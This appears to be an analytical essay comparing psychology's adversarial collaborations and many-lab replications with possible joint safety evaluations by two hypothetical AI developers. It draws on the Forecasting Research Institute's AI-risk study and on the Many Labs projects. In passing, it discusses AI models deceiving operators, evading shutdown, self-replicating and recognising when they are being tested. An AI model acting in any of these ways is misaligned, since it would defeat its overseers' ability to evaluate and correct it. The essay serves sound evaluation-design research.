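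The case most similar to a dispute between AI developers is a Forecasting Research Institute project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes the project, and a version later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). The participants tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They did not test any models.

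Eleven participants were "skeptics": nine superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and two domain experts. The other eleven were "concerned", mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-on-one video calls, usually with a moderator. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this work, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

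The skeptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. In a survey at the end, each group could summarize the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

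#### Looking for a question that would settle it

The organizers asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. Organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four questions.

To compare the questions, the organizers calculated how much each participant could expect to learn from the answer. Let *u* be someone's current probability of catastrophe and *c* the probability that the answer will be yes. Let *u*₁ be the probability of catastrophe they would hold after a yes, and *u*₀ the one after a no. The value of the information is

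*c* · *D*(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) · *D*(*u*₀, *u*), where *D*(*p*, *u*) = *p* log(*p*/*u*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *u*)).

*D* is zero if the answer changes nothing and grows with the size of the change. For someone with *u* = 20%, *c* = 35%, *u*₁ = 28% and *u*₀ = 15.7%, the value of the question is about 0.0045, using logarithms to base 10. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217, so the question has about 2% of the maximum value for this person. That is close to the median for some of the concerned group's best questions. When the organizers instead picked the best question for each person, the median share was 5.3% for concerned participants and 9.5% for skeptics.

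The two groups' best questions hardly overlapped. The table gives medians, which come from different people in different cells, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned / skeptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
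| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster sees at least a 5% risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

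The METR question was expected to narrow the disagreement more than any other, though only slightly. Yael, a concerned participant, put the risk at 22.9%, and Blake, a skeptic, put it at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points (both names are pseudonyms). If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so they would disagree more. If METR did not find them, Yael would go down to 19.4% and they would disagree less. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so they could expect the gap to shrink by about one point, or roughly 5%.

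The same finding could also lead people to opposite conclusions. Some concerned participants would have taken a positive result from METR as bad news because it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would have found it reassuring because it would show that evaluators could catch the problem. Two developers could differ in the same way over a worrying test result, even if they agreed on every number in it.

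Some questions would have driven the groups further apart. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would have dropped to 15% if the named alignment researchers halved their estimates and risen to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic who put it at 0.0000001%, would not have changed her estimate in either case. Both expected the researchers not to change their minds, so the question would have widened the expected gap between them from 30 points to about 33. Another question that split the groups was whether alignment would be solved. A panel chosen by the concerned side would have decided the answer, and the median skeptic would have ignored its ruling. Each group would have learned most if people who reason the way it does had changed their minds.

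The answers were also less stable than their decimal precision implied. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median risk rose to 37% when they assumed that AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030. When the same group spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%. The organizers had too few participants to distinguish reliably between many of the questions.

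One of the events has already happened. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the listed problems (covered that month in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*). The skeptics had thought such a success more likely than the concerned group had. By their own forecasts, it should have changed neither group's views much.

#### What remained

The two groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. The groups differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace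 humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

A disagreement about evidence lay behind this. Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. Concerned participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to a technology this new. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter. Questions about 2030 were unlikely to settle that disagreement.

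The project's design slightly favored one side. Open Philanthropy funded it, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. For the main question, a panel of the funder's own researchers would have decided whether AI had caused the catastrophe. Half of them would have come from its global health work, which offers some balance, but a skeptic could still have objected. A question about American AI policy had a better rule, which would have sent unclear cases to forecasters, half of them recommended by each camp.

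### Why collaborations fail, and whether developers would fail the same way

#### Tests that matter to neither side

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from INTREPID, another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, describes a problem with trying to make the test fair by requiring every theory to make a prediction about every experiment. The theories often try to explain different things, so researchers may settle on an experiment for which all of them make predictions, even if it concerns a minor part of each.

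Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, could do the same. They might agree to test whether a model writes crude phishing emails, because both have a policy on phishing. The test would run smoothly, but neither company would change a release decision because of it. Developers can avoid this problem more easily than theorists can, and would face it only if they insisted that every test matter to both. Alder's biology test can be useful even if Birch predicts nothing about pathogens. Each company can bring a test for the risks that worry it most, as long as the other can check how the test works.

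#### Blaming the set-up

Developers could very easily use the escape that Lakatos described. If Birch's model does badly, Birch can blame unfamiliar agent software. If it does well on a test of deception, Alder can suspect that it recognized the test. Either explanation may well be true, which makes it hard to tell a sound objection from an excuse.

Neuroscientists cannot easily repeat a study of 256 people whenever someone objects to the method, but a developer can often rerun a model with one setting changed, as the government institutes did with temperature and token limits. If Birch declares before the test that the agent software might affect the scores, the partners can run both versions. An objection that nobody raised until after the scores were known deserves less weight, although it could still be right. Rerunning won't help much with a model that recognizes tests, because the partners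 may not know how to build a test it doesn't recognize.

#### Priors and values

The stalemate over AI risk applies most directly to joint safety evaluations. Alder's fear of pathogens and Birch's fear of deception depend partly on facts about a model, which a joint test can measure, but also on how likely and how bad each company thinks a disaster would be, and on what kind of argument it trusts. For example, a study showing that a model is very persuasive would not have refuted the criteria that led OpenAI to stop tracking persuasion.

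Priorities are harder to change than forecasts in one respect. Rosenberg's participants agreed on what a catastrophe was and argued about its probability, but two developers might agree on every probability and still weigh the harms differently. A joint evaluation that aims to make them agree on priorities will therefore probably fail, even if they run it well.

They may not need to agree, though. One skeptic in the AI study argued that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". If Alder and Birch would both delay a release over any risk above 0.5%, a dispute about whether the risk is 1% or 25% doesn't affect the decision. It would matter if Birch's limit were 5%. Partners can avoid some arguments by finding out early which disagreements would lead to different actions.

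#### Time and money

The results of the consciousness study were published more than two years after its protocol. If the medians are typical, participants in the AI study together spent roughly 1,200 hours on forecasts, reading and discussion, not counting work by moderators and analysts. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) needed 6,181 participants to test three rival hypotheses about political ideology and how people update their beliefs.

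Running a model thousands of times costs less than recruiting thousands of people, but AI developers have less time than scientists do. OpenAI had released a newer model before even the quick 2025 exchange was published, so a negotiation on the scale of the consciousness project would produce results about an outdated model. Mellers and colleagues' advice about deadlines therefore matters more for AI than for psychology. Developers could also reuse most of an agreement for later models, whereas scientists usually have to design a new experiment for each dispute.

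#### Pressure from outsiders

Critics of integrated information theory worried that a prominent test would lend it respectability. Developers who publish a joint report could face the same complaint from people who regard loss of control as science fiction, or from those who think talk of distant catastrophes distracts from present harms. A developer that expects this may quietly drop a test that its partner considers essential.

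Reluctance to concede is probably the cause of failure that would be worse for developers than for scientists. Scientists who quarrel over a joint study mostly risk their reputations. A developer that admits a rival was right could also face consequences from regulators, investors and the plaintiffs in a possible lawsuit. Its lawyers might not approve even the mild concessions that Hertwig and Kahneman made in print.

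### The case for the method, and some doubts

Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, psychologists who have campaigned for adversarial collaboration, argue that rival camps working separately can spend decades designing studies that suit their own views. Opponents have the motive and knowledge to spot a loaded question or a comparison that favors one side. On this argument, adversarial collaboration is useful even if neither side changes its mind, because it produces data that both accept. Clark and Tetlock also co-wrote *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues), which starts from the complaint that many scientific disputes go unresolved.

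The argument applies well to joint evaluation. If OpenAI and Anthropic had designed the 2025 scheming tests together, they could have paired the scenarios built against OpenAI's models with a set built against Claude. Hertwig's and Kahneman's follow-up experiments show how much readers can gain when each side runs its own.

The evidence for adversarial collaboration is weaker than its supporters' enthusiasm suggests. Most of it is individual cases and participants' own accounts. The cases described here were not compared with similar disputes that went on in the usual way, so nobody can tell how much the two goal-setting researchers would have worked out by reading each other's methods more carefully. Mellers and colleagues define success as surprising results, insightful discussion and testable hypotheses, a forgiving standard that a collaboration can meet without settling the original question.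 Developers who must soon decide whether to release a model need something more definite, if only an agreed list of what the tests did and did not find.

The participants are also unusual, since scholars who agree to work with an opponent are probably more open to compromise than those who refuse. The organizers of the AI study chose people partly for being collaborative, and moderators still had to step in a few times when discussions became combative. Companies with competing products would probably need an arbiter with more authority than those moderators had.

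## What many-laboratory replication projects show about disputed protocols

Unlike an adversarial collaboration, a many-laboratory replication can go ahead without a willing opponent. When psychologists repeat a published experiment, the original authors may object that the repeat was not a fair test. A developer whose rival has tested its model is in much the same position. Several replication projects designed new experiments to address such objections, so there is some evidence on whether addressing them changes the result.

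### From a published finding to a pooled estimate

The organizers pick a finding and usually narrow it to one statistical result. They write a protocol, using the original materials where they can, and ask the original authors for comments. Each laboratory then recruits its own participants, follows the protocol and contributes its data.

In a registered replication report, reviewers assess the plan before anyone collects data. Bayesian Spectacles' *Musings on Preregistration* quotes the Association for Psychological Science's reasoning that reviewers at that stage have an incentive to make the plan match the original study, so they tend to be constructive rather than combative. Once the reviewers accept the plan, it becomes public, and editors check that every laboratory that joins later follows it.

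*Registered Reports* defines a direct replication as an attempt to reproduce the conditions that existing theory and evidence imply are necessary for the effect. No laboratory can copy everything, so somebody has to decide which conditions those are. If the original experiment used objects familiar to Europeans, a laboratory in Asia can keep the same objects or find ones that are equally familiar locally, and critics can object to either choice. One original author, writing for SPSP (the Society for Personality and Social Psychology), complained that replicators assume "one size fits all", and cited an experiment on the effects of seeing a flag, which one project had run in countries including Italy, Poland, Malaysia and Brazil.

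The organizers usually pool the results with a meta-analysis. Suppose laboratory *i* measures an effect *y*ᵢ with standard error *s*ᵢ, and the true effect varies between laboratories with standard deviation τ. The pooled estimate is the average of the *y*ᵢ with weights 1/(*s*ᵢ² + τ²). A laboratory with a standard error of 0.1 gets four times the weight of one with 0.2 if τ is zero, but only 1.6 times the weight if τ is 0.2. When τ is large, the pooled estimate also depends on which laboratories happened to join.

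### Who picks the findings

The Many Labs projects are the best-known series of this kind. The first, in 2014, replicated 10 of 13 findings (77%). *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) replicated 14 of 28 (50%), and Many Labs 3 (2016) replicated 3 of 10 (30%). These counts come from *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020), which also lists four other large projects with replication rates between 37% and 78%.

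None of these projects repeated a random sample of psychology findings, so much of the spread may come from the choice of what to repeat. Someone could accurately cite the first project to praise the field or the third to attack it. A joint evaluation that reports "the model passed 77% of our safety tests" has the same weakness.

Results varied less between laboratories than the arguments about protocols might suggest. According to Lakens (2022), a psychologist who took part in one such project, the Many Labs studies sometimes included minor variations to test explanations for earlier failures, and these typically made no difference. In Many Labs 5, the organizers combined all the replications of each finding, and τ, a measure of how much effects vary between replications, was above 0.10 for only one of the ten findings.

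Agreement between laboratories on a null result doesn't show that the set-up is unimportant in general. As Lakens notes of a later project, results varied little partly because there was no effect, which left little room for variation. By contrast, when the government AI institutes gave the same model a reading test that it could do well, its scores ranged from 73 to 83 depending on the instructions.

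### Running the objection as a second arm

The Reproducibility Project: Psychology, published in 2015, repeated 100 studies. For 11 of them, the replication team recorded before collecting data that the original authors had raised concerns the final design did not address. Only one of those 11 replications succeeded. Critics led by Daniel Gilbert argued that these unresolved concerns were a likely reason for the failures.

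Many Labs 5 tested this explanation. Ebersole and colleagues took 10 of the 11 studies (they could not recruit enough teams for the eleventh) and prepared two protocols for each. One was the disputed protocol from the earlier project. The other incorporated the original authors' objections and then went through peer review, in many cases by those same authors. The teams tried to make every feasible change that the experts thought important. A journal editor settled the rare disagreements about feasibility.

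Laboratories then ran both protocols. In five of the ten studies, they could randomly assign participants to one or the other. In the other five, meeting the objection made this impossible, for example because it required using students in a laboratory instead of paid workers online. The project had 13,955 participants at 59 sites.

The table shows effect sizes as correlations, where 0 is no effect and a negative number is an effect in the wrong direction.

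| Finding | Main change in the revised protocol | Original study | Disputed protocol, rerun | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to be active affect later behavior (one experiment) | Students in a laboratory, not paid workers online | .38 | .04 | .09 |
| The same (another experiment) | Scrambled sentences, not word fragments, as the prompt | .21 | .01 | −.07 |
| Where people look when they hear an offensive remark | A video about affirmative action beforehand, so that participants understood the scenario | .25 | .15 | .14 |
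| Attending to wholes or details affects judgments of people | Pilot-tested materials | .43 | .03 | .05 |
| Young children are quick to spot snakes | Frogs, not caterpillars, for comparison; only three-year-olds; a larger screen; offline software | .48 | .01 | .04 |
| Instructions to avoid bias weaken the link between implicit and stated racial attitudes | Run in the United States in English, not in Italy in Italian | .35 | .05 | −.16 |
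| People are reluctant to tempt fate | Students at elite universities, not paid workers online | .19 | −.04 | −.01 |
| Restoring people's psychological needs makes them readier to reconcile | A story about a student who has to move out, not an employee back from a honeymoon | .27 | .02 | .09 |
| Negotiators offer more to a happy partner than to an angry one | Nobody with training in psychology or economics; participants unable to see or hear one another | .38 | .06 | .23 |
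| Doubting free will makes people cheat | A different task for weakening the belief, and a revised measure of it | .50 | .04 | .05 |

Revising the protocols to address the objections made almost no difference on average. The median effect was .05 with the revised protocols and .04 with the disputed ones, compared with .37 in the original studies. Ebersole and colleagues estimated the average gain from revision in two ways, as .002 and .014, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded anything above .05.

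The results of individual studies are slightly more open to dispute. The revised protocol produced a significantly larger effect in the study of reconciliation and a significantly smaller one in the study of racial attitudes. With ten comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so neither result is strong evidence on its own. The largest apparent gain was in the negotiation study, but it was not significant, and the restrictions the original authors wanted had left only 119 participants in the revised-protocol arm.

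Counting statistically significant results is a poor way to compare the revised protocols with the disputed ones, because two results can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold without differing much. Two of the ten revised protocols produced a significant effect and none of the disputed ones did, which a supporter of the objections could read as a rise in the success rate from 0% to 20%. But in one of those two cases, the revised and disputed protocols gave statistically indistinguishable results. Ebersole and colleagues reduced the temptation to choose a flattering count by drafting the summary report and sending it to reviewers before the two project leaders knew most of the results.

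#### What the second arm could not show

Expert advice cannot reveal an effect that does not exist, so the project could not tell whether advice helps when there is an effect to find. Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that competent teams had already produced the disputed protocols using the original materials, and that different experts might have given better advice. The results do count against the claim that the specific objections to these protocols explained why these replications failed.

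The same gap would exist if Birch's deception tests found nothing in either Alder's preferred set-up or Birch's. The model might be honest, or both set-ups might be unable to detect its deception. The partners could tell the difference by running both set-ups on a model deliberately trained to deceive. If a set-up misses that model's deception, its clean result for the real model is very weak evidence of honesty.

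A further limitation is that the revised study of children changed the comparison animal, the age group, the screen and the software all at once. If the effect had come back, nobody would have known which change was responsible. Testing each objection separately is more informative, but the work grows quickly, since *k* objections that can be accepted or rejected independently give 2^*k* possible protocols (16 for four objections). Bundling the changes, as Ebersole and colleagues did, was a reasonable way to find out whether the objections mattered at all.

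Outsiders were not much help in deciding which objections to take seriously. In a prediction market run by the organizers, 31 researchers put the average chance of success at 29% for the disputed protocols and 30% for the revised ones. They were right to expect little from the revisions, but their bets had almost no relationship to which replications succeeded.

### Advice that was not endorsement

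Many Labs 4 was designed to test the effect of expertise directly. It repeated a 1994 experiment on terror management theory, which holds that people have psychological defenses against the knowledge that they will die. In the original experiment, Americans who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred a pro-American essay writer to an anti-American one.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes the search for a finding that was generally reliable but might depend on specialist know-how, and for experts willing to help. These aims often conflicted. The researchers then recruited 21 American laboratories and randomly divided them into two groups. The "in-house" laboratories knew which study to repeat but were forbidden to seek expert advice. The "author-advised" laboratories followed a protocol that incorporated extensive suggestions from several of the original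 authors.

Neither the experts nor the novices found the effect. For the organizers this was "the worst possible outcome", because they could not compare how well the two groups reproduce it.

The advisers had not promised to accept the result. At least one original author had said they would not run the study at that time, because data collection ran from September 2016 to May 2017, spanning Donald Trump's election. The organizers took steps to address this concern. They also wrote that consulting the original authors did not mean those authors endorsed the work. That statement was honest, but it left the original authors free to object later.

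#### The dispute about exclusions

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski published a critique in early 2020. Pyszczynski had co-written the 1994 study and advised the project. The three argued that the team had departed from its pre-registered plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 participants in each of the two conditions at every laboratory. When they excluded the smaller samples, they found a significant effect in the original direction.

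In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues checked the registered document. It gave 80 participants per laboratory only as a target, and laboratories' samples would count "as long as they collect at least 60 participants". The 2019 preprint had not applied this 60-participant minimum. The critics were therefore right that the team had departed from its plan, but the exclusion rule they used instead was not in the plan.

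The team responded by following the plan more strictly. The published version, *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022), excluded laboratories with fewer than 60 participants. It also excluded data from 566 people that some in-house laboratories had collected before the registration date. That left about 1,550 participants in 17 laboratories and still showed no clear effect (0.07 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). Hoogeveen and colleagues consider the second exclusion wasteful, because the team had not looked at those data when it wrote the plan.

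Researchers also disputed which participants were suitable. The original authors had suggested that the effect might appear only among white, American-born people, or only among those who also identified strongly with America. Only 34% of participants in the author-advised laboratories met the strictest criterion. Many in-house laboratories had not collected the information needed to apply it, and both the team and its critics applied it only to the author-advised laboratories.

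Hoogeveen and colleagues ran the analysis under every distinct combination of the disputed exclusions rather than choosing one. Three rules about participants, three about sample size and three further yes-or-no choices give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations, of which 45 produce different data sets. For each of these data sets, they calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. In the table, a Bayes factor of 5 means that the data were five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was the same positive effect everywhere. A Bayes factor below 1 means that the data favor an effect.

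| Whose exclusions | Participants | Laboratories | Estimated effect | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published version, loosest rule about participants | 1,544 | 17 | 0.02 | 5.4 |
| Critics, loosest rule | 699 | 7 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| Critics, strictest rule | 225 | 7 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues, loosest rule | 2,211 | 21 | 0.01 | 10.3 |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues, strictest rule | 272 | 9 | 0.05 | 2.8 |

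Of the 45 data sets, 43 gave evidence against an effect. The other two favored an effect by less than 2 to 1, which is negligible evidence. The critics' choices mostly made the data uninformative, since their strictest rule kept only about a tenth of the participants. They had argued for excluding small samples because these have little power, but the exclusions reduced the power of the whole analysis.

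The two sides' rules led them to different conclusions, so in a joint evaluation either side could have determined the result by controlling the exclusions alone. Running all the combinations revealed this and showed that most reasonable choices led to the same conclusion. But the method isn't neutral, because counting 43 out of 45 gives every combination equal weight, and Hoogeveen and colleagues concede that some may be more plausible. They also departed from their registered plan, which had covered only one of the three rules about participants. They disclosed this, and the extra analyses tested the critics' position more fully.

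The result also covers only one claim of the theory. A later *Registered Replication Report* tested another claim with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and supported it. It found that researchers can prompt death-related thoughts, and that the effect is stronger when they measure those thoughts without a delay. Roy Baumeister, a long-standing opponent of the theory, reports that his own laboratory has reproduced the disputed effect more than a dozen times. His opposition makes this report hard to dismiss as partisan, though results from a single laboratory lack the safeguards of a registered project.

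### When the objectors run the next test

Baumeister was on the other side of a similar argument about ego depletion, the idea that exercising self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. In 2016, a registered replication led by Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis found almost no effect. Although the organizers had consulted Baumeister beforehand, he and Kathleen Vohs objected to the task meant to tire participants. In earlier versions, people got used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text, then had to break the habit to follow a complicated new rule. The replication's computerized version skipped the habit-forming step, so they argued that it didn't demand much self-control.

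Vohs then led her own multi-site test, published in 2021, in which teams used different combinations of tasks. That made it harder to blame a null result on one badly chosen procedure. Lakens reports that the pooled effect was 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The researchers had specified in advance that they expected an effect of around 0.30 if ego depletion was real, which is more than twice the upper end of that interval.

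This is probably the strongest kind of negative result in the replication literature, because the people who believed in the effect had designed the test. It did not end the argument. A critic of such defenses, who writes the blog Replication Index, describes a later article that stresses coordination errors and deviations between the laboratories. The critic replies that if minor procedural noise can wipe out an effect at many sites, the effect must be extremely fragile. That seems right, but a fragile effect can still be real. The distinction would matter a great deal for a dangerous behavior in an AI model, since a model that deceives people only under rare conditions may meet those conditions once it has millions of users.

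### A camera in the room

The dispute about facial feedback concerns a 1988 study in which Fritz Strack and two colleagues reported that people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, than while holding it between their lips. A registered replication in 2016 found almost no difference.

The original experiment had no camera, but the replication's organizers filmed participants to check that they held the pen correctly. Strack objected, among other things, that being filmed could make people monitor themselves and rely less on their bodily feelings.

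Tom Noah, Yaacov Schul and Ruth Mayo later ran the pen task both with and without a camera, and found the effect only without it. This single study was much smaller than the replication it was meant to explain, so it doesn't prove Strack right. But it shows that a complaint made after the results can lead to a proper experiment if it names one feature of the set-up and predicts what will happen without it, rather than just saying that the replicators lacked skill.

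The Many Smiles Collaboration (2022) then brought supporters and critics of the hypothesis together to design new tests. Besides the pen task, the tests included copying smiling faces in photographs and moving particular facial muscles as instructed. Copying and deliberate movement both made people report slightly more happiness, but the evidence from the pen task was inconclusive. The results therefore supported the broad hypothesis but left its best-known demonstration in doubt. If either camp had chosen a single task for the whole study, the answer would have been simpler and less accurate.

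### What prior approval is worth

Lakens groups Many Labs 4, the 2021 ego depletion test and Many Smiles with other projects that involved the original authors. In his view, the main strength of these projects is that the original authors approve the final design as the best test they know of. If the replication fails, they cannot easily blame a neglected background condition without admitting that they did not understand their effect well enough to predict when it would occur.

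The original researchers' involvement varied across these projects. In Many Labs 4, the original authors gave advice, but the organizers expressly declined to call it an endorsement. The organizers of the 2016 ego depletion study consulted Baumeister beforehand, but the design was not his. Vohs led the 2021 test. Later objections narrowed accordingly, from whether the study had used the right task to how well the laboratories had carried it out.

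In another of Lakens's examples, the original authors approved the interpretation of the results as well as the method. The replication tested the action-sentence compatibility effect, in which people respond faster when the movement they have to make matches one described in a sentence. Beforehand, the replication team and the original authors together registered what different results would mean. They would treat an effect under 50 milliseconds as negligible and inconsistent with the theory, while one between 50 and 100 milliseconds would fit the theory but not the earlier literature. The team tested 903 native English speakers and 375 non-native speakers. The median effects were close to zero, all within the range both groups had agreed to call negligible, so there was much less left to dispute.

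A developer that approves a rival's test should therefore say what it is approving. Birch might accept that Alder's prompts are clear, that its agent software runs Birch's model properly, or that a deception rate above 2% would be a real problem. If Birch approved only the prompts, it could still dispute everything else.

### Models as the subjects of a replication

Developers can compare disputed set-ups more cleanly than psychologists usually can. Many Labs 5 could randomly assign participants in only half of its studies, but two developers can give the same model the same tasks under both set-ups. A fixed version of a model also stays the same between runs, whereas human participants' attitudes may change after an event such as an election.

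They still need enough runs. Suppose the model deceives its operator in 3% of runs in Alder's set-up and 5% in Birch's. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the partners need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500

runs in each arm. That is more than most psychology laboratories could collect in years, but often feasible with a model.

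Running the same model many times can also create false confidence. Many Labs 5 recruited thousands of different people, whereas 3,000 runs of one model are 3,000 observations of one subject and don't measure how the next model will behave. Extra runs also don't make up for a small set of test scenarios. If deception rates vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over 13 scenarios (the number in OpenAI's 2025 scheming test) has a standard error of at least 10/√13, or about 2.8 points, as an estimate for scenarios of that kind in general, however many times each one is run. To reduce that error, the partners would have to write more scenarios, preferably with both sides contributing.

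A developer may also well withdraw a commercial model before a dispute about its test results is settled. Many Labs 4 finished collecting data in 2017 and published its final version in 2022, after a critique and a reanalysis. An agreement to rerun disputed tests is useful only if the developer also promises to keep the tested version available until the dispute is over.

The incentives also differ. The psychologists who objected in these disputes wanted an effect to appear, so they complained that the test was too weak to find it. A developer usually wants its model to show no dangerous behavior, so it will tend to complain that a test was too aggressive and provoked something that would not happen in ordinary use, while its partner complains about weak tests. A second arm can test either objection, but the developer's calls for a gentler protocol and its partner's for a stronger one. If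 Birch's model deceives people only in Alder's high-pressure scenarios, a gentler arm with no deception would show that the behavior depends on pressure, but it would not refute Alder. The two companies could still disagree about how often users will apply that pressure.

The camera Strack objected to is the closest parallel to a model that recognizes a test. Psychologists could remove the camera, but a model may detect a test from an implausible company name, an unusually tidy set of files or the moral dilemma itself, and the partners may not know which. They can remove suspected clues one at a time and see whether the behavior changes. If it does, the original objection was sound. If it doesn't, they may have removed the wrong clue, so a null result in the second arm is weaker evidence against the objection for a model than it was in the pen experiment.

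## Choosing the tests

Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, have to choose their tests, whereas the replication teams mostly argued about how to run an experiment that somebody had already chosen. The choice of tests alone can determine whose model looks more dangerous.

### One set of results, four averages

Suppose Alder makes model X, Birch makes model Y, and they test both models for two kinds of harm. Misuse tests check whether a model helps people do harm. Autonomy tests check whether it acts against its operator's wishes, for example by deceiving the operator. X fails 10% of the misuse tests and 30% of the autonomy tests, while Y fails 25% and 12%. Each model does better on the harm its developer worries about most (misuse for Alder, autonomy for Birch), as one would expect if each developer worked hardest on that harm.

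| How the partners combine the results | X's failure rate | Y's failure rate | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's weights: misuse 0.8, autonomy 0.2 | 14% | 22.4% | Y |
| Birch's weights: misuse 0.2, autonomy 0.8 | 26% | 14.6% | X |
| Equal weights | 20% | 18.5% | X, narrowly |
| Plain average over eight misuse tests and four autonomy tests | 16.7% | 20.7% | Y |

If misuse has weight *w*, X's overall failure rate is 10*w* + 30(1 − *w*) and Y's is 25*w* + 12(1 − *w*). The two rates are equal when *w* = 18/33, or about 0.55, and Y's is higher above that point and X's below it. So if the partners average twelve tests, six of each kind, X has the higher failure rate. If they replace one autonomy test with a seventh misuse test that has the same failure rates as the other six, Y does.

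A plain average weights each risk by its number of tests, so it is not neutral even though nobody chose the weights. In the last row, misuse gets two-thirds of the weight only because the partners had eight misuse tests and four autonomy tests.

The effect of equal weights depends on how the partners divide up the harms. If they split misuse into biology and hacking, with the same failure rates in both, and weight the three categories equally, misuse again gets two-thirds of the weight and Y becomes the worse model. Real developers' frameworks divide harms differently, so "equal weights" would mean something different under each. The ranking also depends on how difficult the tests are. If easier autonomy tests halved both models' failure rates, to 15% and 6%, equal weights would give X 12.5% and Y 15.5%, reversing the ranking. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a proposal for ranking AI systems by voting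 methods, points out that averaging assumes all the scores are the same kind of thing. A 1% failure rate on a pathogen test is not the same kind of thing as a 1% failure rate on a test of rude language.

Such reversals are easy to find in real data. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared two standard machine-learning methods, gradient boosting and logistic regression, on 66 datasets. Gradient boosting did better on average, but someone who reported only the five datasets most favorable to logistic regression could show the opposite. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), almost every method ranked best under some combination of reasonable design and analysis choices and worst under another. The choice of datasets and performance measure affected the rankings much more than the rule for combining results did,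 and rankings varied more with fewer datasets. Neither study concerned safety, but a joint evaluation with a dozen tests is probably at least as vulnerable to such reversals.

### Counting votes instead of averaging

The partners could avoid weights by treating each test as a vote for the model that does better on it. With two models and two kinds of harm, this gives a tie, since X wins on misuse and Y wins on autonomy. With more models, the result can be incoherent.

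Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from a language-model benchmark with 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so no model is best. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

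Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. Suppose there are at least three models and at least two measures, and a rule has to produce a consistent overall ranking from any possible set of rankings. Then the rule cannot meet all of these conditions:

- If every measure ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the measures rank A against B, and not on any other model.
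- No single measure always decides the overall order.

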